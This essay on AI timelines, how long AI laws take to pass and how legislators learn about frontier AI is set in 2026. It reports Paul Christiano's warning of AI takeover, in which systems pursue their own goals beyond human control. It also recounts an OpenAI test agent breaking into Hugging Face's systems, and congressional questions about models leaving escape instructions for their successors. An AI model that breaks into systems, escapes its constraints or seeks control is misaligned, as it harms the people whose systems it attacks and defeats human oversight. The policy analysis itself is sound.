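# Public attention to AI policy when legislators may have little time before transformative AI

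## Transformative AI, timelines and political attention

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. It does not exist yet. Legislators who want rules in place before it arrives need time to learn about the technology and pass laws. They also need a reason to spend that time on AI while voters are asking them about other issues. How much time they have depends on when transformative AI arrives, and forecasters' estimates differ by decades.

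The United States Congress that voters elected in November 2026 sits from January 3, 2027 to January 3, 2029. A week after the election, one group of forecasters concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. A separate panel of experts and forecasters had answered a comparable question that spring with a median of 2050. If the first group is right, the new Congress may be the last that can write rules before such AI arrives, whereas the panel's median would leave time for about ten more Congresses. Major laws often take years to pass and apply, and technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which scholars call the pacing problem.

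### What the forecasters are forecasting

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by ability. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person, and superintelligence means AI that does practically everything better than people can.

An AGI could run in a company's data centre for years before it changed most of the economy. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) argues that even if all progress stopped today, the AI already in use would take more than a decade to work through institutions and labour markets. AI could also have large effects before AGI exists. A system that is good only at AI research could design a better successor, which could design a better one still. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and a fast version of it an intelligence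 explosion.

A forecast date means little unless the milestone is specified. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. The first, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", is reached roughly when a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, requires a single software system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who are trying to identify it as an AI. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, with criteria that are easier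 to meet.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, the expert panel with the 2050 median. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining AGI, so it is hard to see how anyone could score the prediction a year later.

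| Source | When made | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 or shortly before | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027 (middle half: September 2026 to November 2029) |
| Metaculus | October 2026 or shortly before | General AI | Median November 2030 (middle half: March 2028 to October 2036) |
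| LEAP, as Lee reports it | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050 |

Swapping one milestone for another produces nonsense quickly. Metaculus forecasters also expect about 28 months to pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligence. Add that to September 2027 and superintelligence arrives around January 2030, ten months *before* the median date for general AI. (Adding medians is crude, and different people answered the different questions, but that is rather the point.)

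### A timeline is a spread of dates

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the dates when transformative AI might arrive. The median is the date by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived, and the tails are the less likely dates at the early and late ends.

Both the early and late tails of the Metaculus forecast for general AI matter to somebody drafting a law. The median is November 2030, but the forecasters put a quarter of the probability before late March 2028, and a straight line from there to the median gives about one chance in three by January 2029. A legislator who saw only the median might conclude that the matter belongs to a later Congress. The forecasters also put a quarter of the probability after October 2036, close to the end of the fourth Congress after this one.

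The forecasts also change over time. In early 2025, the median forecast on the same Metaculus question (2020) was April 2030. By February 2026 it was April 2033, according to a copy that Longterm Wiki preserved, a three-year shift that exceeds the two-year length of a Congress. By that autumn, the median had moved most of the way back to April 2030.

Some campaigners think AI timelines get too much attention. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, argued that advocates should choose plans that work on any timeline and stop adjusting them to each new forecast. A commenter, tlevin, agreed that people plan too much around a median year and too little around a distribution, but held that the distribution still settles practical questions, such as whether the current US administration will make the most important decisions. Another commenter, Davidmanheim, replied that if the threat is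 mass unemployment or extinction, the same policies are needed whether it is five years away or seven. That seems right about the content of the policies, but two years is long enough for an election, so different legislators may be voting on them.

### Why the forecasts moved in 2026, and who is unmoved

The AI Futures Project revised its timelines modestly through most of 2026. In February, according to Observer, the project's members expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder", a lesser milestone that covers only software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

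Then on November 5 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a report on Anthropic, one of the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that by November had been less than 4%. They then projected forward using several methods, which gave central dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

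Much depends on that one report, yet outsiders mostly cannot check its evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Even sympathetic readers disagree about how much to conclude. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

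Company leaders, who have products to sell and investors to impress, tend to name early dates, often without defining what they are predicting. At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei projected that AI would handle most software engineering from end to end within six to 12 months. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) collects other statements from that winter. Elon Musk expected AGI by the end of 2026, having earlier said 2025. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI gave 12 to 18 months for human-level performance on most professional tasks, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave roughly even odds of AGI by 2030. By October, Google co-founder Sergey Brin was describing recursive self-improvement (RSI) as already under way, saying that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (quoted in therandomarchivist's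 *2027*).

Many informed people doubt short timelines. In the TechBullion collection, the researcher Andrej Karpathy placed AGI a decade away. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that near-term projections are "widely off the mark". In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, according to which AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends behind short timelines would predict.

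Different definitions do not fully explain the gap between these camps. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is, if anything, a higher bar for ability than LEAP's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's median is 2050. LEAP's definition also includes a cost limit, but that could hardly account for two decades. Timing may explain some of the gap, since LEAP's survey closed on May 11, six months before the METR report. Forecasters have made large revisions before. Ajeya Cotra's landmark 2020 forecast centred on the 2050s, but by 2022 Cotra had moved to 2040, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts. In November 2026 Cotra, by then at METR, wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

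### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano's warning drew the most notice that month. He helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking for himself in Toronto on November 9, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Those three years end in November 2029, ten months after the new Congress ends.

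Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as one individual trying to stop the American military. This is an extreme case of loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The forecast is therefore about a consequence of powerful AI, since a takeover requires that powerful enough systems exist, try to take over, and succeed. Anyone who thinks takeover is likely by some date must think it at least as likely that such systems will have arrived by then.

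Christiano declined to attach a firm number to the three-year claim, saying that no quantitative model or comparable past events exist and that any figure is subjective opinion. The "coin flip" that some accounts repeat is his estimate for a world that builds AI in the fastest and easiest way it can, which he hopes will not happen. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15% chance within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which cites Gizmodo. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that, in a podcast after the lectures, he gave an estimate of capability alone: a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nothing slows.

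Mother Jones calls the idea of an AI overthrowing a government within six months an outlier even among people who work on extreme AI risks. Most of them expect such dangers in a few years, though all of them now expect them sooner than they used to.

### How past forecasts did

One way to choose between forecasters is to compare their track records. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in October. Superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that things they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

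Some of the misses were large. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October, according to Todd, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the pace of progress, but it missed by less. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace,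 a figure later revised to about 75%.

This is decent evidence against treating the superforecasters' caution as the safe default, and against dismissing company leaders outright. If Todd's ratio applies to Amodei's forecast of six to 12 months, AI would take over most software engineering between mid-2026 and the start of 2029.

The misses in Todd's scores are much weaker evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. They concern test scores, revenue and mathematics, and they are not independent, because Todd attributes many of them to the same mistaken doubt that the faster trend since 2024 would last. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and these are the outcomes closest to the definition of transformative AI. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast, which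 has come true, from the prediction that it will transform the world, which so far has not. Todd's scores are a reason to shift the slower forecasts earlier, but they don't show by how much.

### Concern, salience, attention and will

Congress might not act even if it knew when transformative AI would arrive. Its decision would depend on several things that people often lump together as "public concern". An invented example shows how they differ.

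Suppose a pollster asks a nurse in Ohio to name the country's biggest problems, and she names rent and groceries. The pollster then asks whether AI worries her, and she says it does, very much. This is prompted concern, the worry that people report when asked about AI. She votes on rent and groceries, so AI has low salience for her, meaning it ranks low against other issues. That month an AI company leaks thousands of medical records. The story leads the news for a week and her senator holds two hearings. Political attention is now high, meaning that voters, media, candidates and legislators are giving the issue a lot of time and effort. (Salience is the part of political attention found among voters.) Then a bill on AI safety reaches the senator's committee. A large employer in the state opposes it, and a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give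 money to candidates, threatens to campaign against its supporters. The senator shelves the bill and instead backs preemption, a federal rule that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. The senator lacks political will, the willingness of people in power to accept losses in order to act.

Political scientists would call the leak a focusing event, a sudden event that draws wide attention to a problem. They call the limited period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that a law can pass, a policy window. Here the problem was widely covered and the bill was written, but the politics were unfavourable, so the window did not open.

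## How long AI laws take, set against the forecasts

Even if the senator in that example had backed the bill and it had become law, companies might not have had to obey it for years. A law goes through many stages before anyone enforces it, and AI keeps changing throughout.

### The pacing problem

New AI models can appear every few months, while legislatures work in sessions and agencies often take years to revise a rule. This mismatch, known as the pacing problem, leaves some technologies under rules written for older ones and others under no rules. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar David Collingridge, makes it worse. Early on, nobody can foresee a technology's harms well enough to regulate it, and by the time the harms are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is hard.

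The European Union's AI Act ran into the pacing problem before it passed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on April 21, 2021. The proposal sorted AI by what people use it for, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people could use for almost anything. Six days after that, the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member governments meet, adopted its negotiating position, according to its *Timeline*. Before the law passed, the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that ChatGPT runs on (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). Here the delay helped a little, since a law passed in mid-2022 would have needed amending by the end of the year.

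### From a worry to an enforced rule

An issue first has to get onto the legislative agenda, which took about three years for AI in the EU. The Commission published policy papers on AI from 2018, Parliament passed resolutions, and in October 2020 the heads of government asked for a clear definition of high-risk AI. Then somebody drafts a text, and committees examine it, amend it and often decline to advance it. Each chamber votes, and in the United States a governor or president can veto the bill.

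California's SB 53 went from introduction to law in under nine months. It requires the largest developers of frontier AI to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records seven favourable committee votes and three floor votes. The bill also spent a month on the "suspense file", where the appropriations committee holds bills that cost money until it decides on them together. In September, lawmakers suspended three procedural rules within eight days to pass it.

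Lawmakers usually set a law's start date some months after it is signed so that companies can prepare. Many technical laws also need standards, which are detailed documents defining what counts as compliance. An agency can investigate and fine companies only after these steps, and after it has hired people who understand the technology.

The table gives dates for six AI bills, five of which became law. The last column shows the years from introduction to the start of the main duties.

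| Bill | Introduced | Final passage | Signed | In force | Main duties start | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 21, 2021 | May 21, 2024 | June 13, 2024 | August 1, 2024 | December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (high-risk uses) | 6.6 and 7.3 |
| California SB 1047 | February 7, 2024 | End of August 2024 | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | – | – | – |
| California SB 53 | January 7, 2025 | September 13, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | 1.0 |
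| New York RAISE Act | March 5, 2025 | June 12, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | 1.8 |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 24, 2025, as a bill about loans | May 29, 2026 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Many in 2028 | Not comparable |
| Federal TAKE IT DOWN Act | June 18, 2024; again January 16, 2025 | April 28, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | May 19, 2026 (platforms) | 1.9 from the first attempt |

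The 6.6-year figure somewhat overstates how long the EU took to regulate frontier AI, because it is based on the high-risk duties, which mostly concern particular uses of AI. The chapter on general-purpose models, the part of the law most relevant here, has applied since August 2, 2025, 4.3 years after the proposal. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises those models, was due to take on its full enforcement role a year later (ComplexDiscovery, 2026), 5.3 years after the proposal.

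California's AI safety law looks quick only if the count leaves out the state's first attempt, SB 1047. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) follows that bill from its introduction in February 2024 through a Senate vote of 32 to 1, heavy amendments in August, and final votes in both chambers to Governor Gavin Newsom's veto. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). That was 1.9 years after SB 1047 was introduced.

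New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier AI, in 99 days. Governor Kathy Hochul then took 190 days to sign it, nearly all the time she had, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. During those 190 days, negotiators cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement that developers publish safety plans before releasing a model. Hochul signed the act under an agreement to amend it. On January 6, 2026, legislators introduced a bill to do so, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes.

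The filing date of Illinois's SB 315 is almost useless for measuring how long the state's AI law took. The bill began as a change to the Predatory Loan Prevention Act, and a Senate amendment replaced the entire text with an AI safety act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). That act had first appeared in a separate bill, SB 3312. The Senate passed the new text on May 21, 2026, and the legislature finished with it on May 29. Sources disagree about when the law takes effect. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, gives January 1, 2028, while Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives January 1, 2027, with many duties starting in 2028. The table uses the law firm's date because its account is more detailed and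 probably explains the 2028 date.

Illinois could move in eight days because its law closely follows those of California and New York, which had already done most of the drafting. By the time of the votes, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. A legislature that starts from a tested text can skip many of the arguments that delayed the first legislature to consider it.

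The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only federal law in the table. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed the first bill in December 2024, but the House did not act before that Congress ended, so the sponsors had to reintroduce it in January 2025. The House then passed it by 409 votes to 2. Even with almost no opposition in Congress, platforms did not have to comply until 23 months after the first bill was introduced.

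California, New York and Congress each took 1.8 or 1.9 years from the first bill to the main duties, while the EU took more than three times as long for its high-risk rules. But the EU was writing detailed rules for dozens of uses of AI in 27 countries. The state laws mostly require a handful of companies to publish plans and report incidents, so the gap doesn't show that American legislatures are three times as efficient. SB 53, which the California State Assembly analysis calls "much narrower" than the bill that Newsom vetoed, passed quickly partly because it required less.

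### Late standards and missing inspectors

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them. The amendment gives two reasons. The technical standards that companies were meant to follow to show compliance were late, and many governments were late in setting up the national authorities that would supervise the companies.

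The Commission proposed this amendment on November 19, 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The process took eight months, less than a quarter of the time the original law needed, and finished six days before the old deadline. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, explains that legislators gave the new dates "utmost priority" because the duties were about to start. Although the purpose here was to delay a law, EU institutions can evidently act quickly when there is a fixed deadline and companies want the change.

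The Commission had proposed a flexible date. The duties would have started within six or 12 months of a decision confirming that the standards were ready, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The Council and Parliament rejected this and set fixed dates. Companies can now plan around those dates, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice.

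Even the fixed dates will not cover everything in use. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, it can generally keep selling the same design without meeting them, until it changes the design significantly. An old design could therefore stay outside the rules for years. (Companies update AI products often, so the exemption may matter less for AI than it would for lifts or medical scanners.)

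Banning a specific product is much quicker than writing a standard for building an acceptable one. During negotiations on the same amendment, legislators added a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They set the ban to start in December 2026, just over a year after the Commission's proposal.

American states have mostly avoided the standards stage by letting companies write their own safety plans. Illinois will bring back part of that stage in 2028, when large developers will need a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to Dougherty, the industry group TechNet complained to legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. TechNet has an interest in weaker rules, but the EU's experience suggests the complaint has some merit.

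### Laws that passed in days

Legislatures can move far faster than they did in any case in the table. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance and police powers, two days after its sponsors introduced the final bill. President George W. Bush signed it the next day, October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. In 2008, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page plan to rescue the banks on September 20, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The House voted down the resulting bill on September 29, and the stock market plunged. Four days later, the House passed a revised version and Bush signed it. President Donald Trump signed the CARES Act, a $2.2 trillion response to the pandemic, on March 27, 2020, eight days after its introduction.

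All three laws followed indisputable harm that was getting worse, or seemed likely to recur, while Congress debated. The government already had proposals ready, including some that the Justice Department had wanted for years before 2001. Party leaders negotiated the texts themselves and bypassed most of the usual committee work. In 2008 and 2020 they also put the emergency law inside an unrelated bill that was already partway through Congress, a method Illinois later used for SB 315.

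The laws were also fast to carry out, because they gave money and powers to agencies that already existed. On October 14, 2008, eleven days after the signature, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks. Officials had presented the plan to Congress mainly as a way to buy bad mortgage assets, but the law was loose enough to allow this. In 2020 the tax authority knew where to send most people's money and began paying it out in April.

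Members of Congress had little time to read the PATRIOT Act, which is partly why they set many of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. An AI law passed that quickly could probably let an existing official order a company to stop doing something, but it could not so easily create a team that knows which AI systems are dangerous, or a test to identify them.

### An illustration: a race between a law and a date

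A simple calculation shows how much these delays matter under different timelines. It is an illustration only, and makes no forecast of its own.

Assume that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it has not arrived yet. If the median is *m* years from now, the chance that it has still not arrived halves every *m* years, like the remaining amount of a radioactive substance with that half-life. A law that takes *L* years is then in force first with probability

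P = 2^(−L/m)

If the median forecast for transformative AI is three years away and the chance of arrival is the same each year, that chance is about 21% a year. A law that takes one year therefore has about a 79% chance of being completed before transformative AI arrives.

The durations in the table come from real laws. California's SB 53 took roughly one year, or 1.9 years counting its failed predecessor. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also took 1.9 years, from the first bill to the start of platforms' duties. The EU AI Act took 3.3 years to enter into force and will have taken 6.6 years by the time its first high-risk duties apply.

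| Median arrival | 1 year | 1.9 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 50% | 27% | 10% | 1% |
| In 3 years | 79% | 64% | 47% | 22% |
| In 10 years | 93% | 88% | 80% | 63% |
| In 24 years | 97% | 95% | 91% | 83% |

The bottom row corresponds roughly to the LEAP panel's median of 2050. Someone who believes that forecast has little reason to rush, because even the slowest law here will probably arrive in time. The top row corresponds to a median at the end of 2027, close to what the AI Futures Project expects for its Superhuman AI Researcher (a lower bar than transformative AI). On that forecast, an EU-style law introduced today is very unlikely to arrive in time, and even a California-style one has only about an even chance. People who disagree about how urgent a bill is may therefore agree completely about its contents.

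Shortening the legislative process also helps more when transformative AI is forecast to arrive sooner. If the median forecast is three years away, cutting a 3.3-year process to 2.3 years raises the chance of finishing before transformative AI from 47% to 59%. The same cut raises it only from 80% to 85% if the median is ten years away.

A federal bill introduced when the new Congress opens in January 2027 would be in force at the end of that year if it moved as fast as SB 53. If it took 1.9 years, it would take effect around the end of November 2028, about five weeks before the same Congress ends. At the AI Act's pace, it would enter into force in April 2030, a few months after the three-year period in Christiano's warning ends, and its main duties would start in August 2033. These dates don't account for a presidential veto or a Senate filibuster, either of which could stop the bill.

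There are several reasons to distrust the percentages:

- The yearly chance is probably not constant. Metaculus forecasters put the median for general AI about four years away, and on this model a quarter of the probability would then fall before the summer of 2028 and a quarter after late 2034. The forecasters' own dates are March 2028 and October 2036, so they think both very early and very late arrival more likely than the model does.
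- The model assumes that the bill passes. If a bill has one chance in three of passing, the 79% becomes 26%. SB 1047 got through both chambers and still never became law.
- The law and the technology affect each other. Legislators may hurry as powerful AI gets closer, and a strict enough law could itself delay the arrival.
- Winning the race may achieve nothing. A law can be in force and still be badly designed or poorly enforced. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois law, told Dougherty that its auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan. A company could pass this audit and still release something risky.
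- A law can also matter after it has lost the race. Transformative AI would probably take years to spread through the economy, and rules on liability, unemployment or who may use the technology could still do a lot of good then. A law meant to prevent loss of control is different, because it may be useless if it comes even slightly late.

The last two points have opposite effects, and their relative importance depends on the law. The calculation is most useful for rules that must be working before transformative AI arrives, such as safety testing before a company deploys a dangerous model. For those rules, the percentages are probably too high, because a rule can be in force and still fail.

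### What European experts expect

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a small survey from the spring of 2024 that asked specialists directly whether governments would keep up. The survey was a Policy Delphi, which aims to bring out experts' disagreements and the reasons for them. In an ordinary Delphi study, researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds, keep them anonymous to one another, and report the answers back so that they can converge on a view. The second round of this survey did not ask people to revise their first answers, and newcomers could join.

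The researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, and 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round in April and May, 19 answered the second in May and June, and 12 answered both. Participants rated statements from 1 to 5 for likelihood and desirability, and could explain their answers in writing.

Eighteen of the 22 respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, resulting in regulatory gaps. The other four were neutral. One respondent, a policymaker, wrote that democracies decide slowly because they have to consult every group in society. An academic objected that the lag is "an old argument and not universally true", since laws such as the AI Act do not depend on one technology and set expectations that new technologies have to meet.

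When the same people were asked to choose the three most important gaps in the EU's approach, only five of 22 included the speed of technology, while twelve chose the concentration of power in large American AI companies. Somebody can expect the law to lag and still think that other failures do more harm. Respondents also found the ranking questions hard to answer, which Ojanen and colleagues list as a limit of the study.

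The survey is weak evidence for whether regulation will keep up. Only one in seven of those invited responded, almost none of them from industry, and people who worry about regulation were probably more likely to respond. The statement combined a claim about speed with a claim about its consequences. The survey also took place before the AI Act entered into force and more than two years before METR's report of faster progress at Anthropic. At most, it shows that European AI policy specialists commonly expected the law to fall behind, even before the forecasts became as short as they are now.

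The second round is more useful, because it asked what would keep the AI Act effective as the technology changes. The first choice among the six options was enough money and staff for the AI Office and national authorities, which 15 of the 18 who answered rated important. A technology-neutral definition of AI, which avoids naming particular techniques, came well below that, and "sandboxes", where companies test products under a regulator's supervision, came last. EU officials have put a lot of faith in technology-neutral wording and sandboxes. Two years after that round, in the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, the European Parliament and Council of the EU were still telling the Commission to give the AI Office "a sufficient number of permanent personnel".

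## How legislators learn about advanced AI

Legislators cannot write AI rules well without good advice. Few have a technical background, and almost everything they know about frontier AI comes from other people, often people with a stake in the rules.

### What the writer of a rule has to know

Suppose a member of Congress wants to require companies to test frontier models for dangerous hacking skills before releasing them. She has to decide which models the rule covers, which tests count, who runs them, and what happens when a model fails.

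Legislators also have to know at what stage of development an AI system can become dangerous. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was an AI agent it had been testing internally, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026). A rule that applied only once a model was released might not have covered this attack.

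In the letter, House Democrats asked OpenAI 23 questions and set a deadline of August 24. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints, which legislators cannot look up for themselves (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Republicans were in much the same position. The Republican chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee and its senior Democrat had written to OpenAI that they looked forward to working with industry to understand the limits of its safeguards (Ogles and Ramirez, 2026).

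House Speaker Mike Johnson drew a stronger conclusion that September, telling CNN that "Congress is obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology, and that any regulation had to be a partnership with the companies (Common Dreams, *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*). Johnson is right that developers know more about the technical detail. But Congress also knows less about pharmacology than any drug company, and it regulates drugs by relying on experts whom the companies do not employ. The harder question is whether Congress has enough such experts for AI.

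### Staff, researchers and the office that Congress closed

Most members of Congress rely first on their staff. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, and the aide who handles technology usually handles several other subjects too. Committees have more specialised staff, and fellowship programmes such as TechCongress place technologists in congressional offices, usually with money from outside foundations. Constituents tell members which harms worry them, but rarely how a rule for testing AI systems should work.

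Congress also has its own researchers. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions in confidence and does not recommend policies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) mainly audits federal agencies but also writes reports on new technologies.

Until 1995, Congress had a third body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whose only job was to explain science and technology to it. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. It produced about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Republicans won Congress in 1994 promising to cut spending, beginning with Congress's own, and the following year they ended the office's funding of about $20 million a year. Critics thought its work was slow and duplicated what others did. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the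 office by funding it again. The House tried to restore the funding in 2019 but did not succeed.

The GAO took over part of the OTA's job. It began writing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. That team does serious work, but it is part of an auditing agency, and legislators oversee its choice of topics less closely than they did the OTA's.

Reopening the Office of Technology Assessment in its old form would help less if transformative AI arrives soon than its supporters tend to assume. Its big studies often took more than a year. An 18-month study that began when the new Congress opens in January 2027 would arrive in July 2028, six months before that Congress ends, and would describe the models of 2027. A permanent staff that members could call on the day of an incident would be more useful. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and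 Technology writes briefings of about four pages, a format that seems better suited to AI than a long study.

### Nine forums behind closed doors

The Senate's biggest attempt to learn about AI came in 2023, when Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organised three briefings for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums", all closed to the public. Senators, whose average age is about 64, were far behind on the technology, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

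More than 60 senators came to the first forum, on September 13. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Jensen Huang, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers. Later forums were smaller, and each covered one subject, such as elections, copyright or national security. The eighth was about "doomsday scenarios". By the time the forums ended in December, senators had heard from more than 150 people.

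Schumer and three other senators published the result in May 2024 as a "roadmap", which contained no bill. It recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. On safety, it mostly left questions for the Senate's committees to work out, such as when a model should need testing before release.

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected in June 2023 to the Senate's closed-door meetings on AI, and returned to the subject after the 2026 election. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they complain that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators while the press and public could not check the executives' claims. The Senate released no comprehensive record of the discussions. Hickok and Rotenberg also partly blame the closed format for the failure of several bipartisan bills, including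 ones on deceptive election ads and personal data. They argue that without public hearings, hardly anyone understood the proposals or why they were needed. They want the next majority leader to hold public hearings early in 2027, with workers, parents and independent scientists as witnesses, and to set a timetable for legislation.

Their complaint about the missing record is convincing, but their explanation of why the bills failed is less convincing, because Congress held many *public* AI hearings in the same period. Altman testified on live television in May 2023 and asked senators to license powerful models. Four months later, two senators on that panel, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published an outline for a licensing law, which did not pass either. Schumer blames Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

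Another weakness of the forums was that they taught senators about the AI of 2023, and Raw Story notes that many of the advances they heard about are now obsolete. Public hearings would have had the same problem. If legislators learn about AI in a single series of sessions, they will need another series every year or two.

### The House task force

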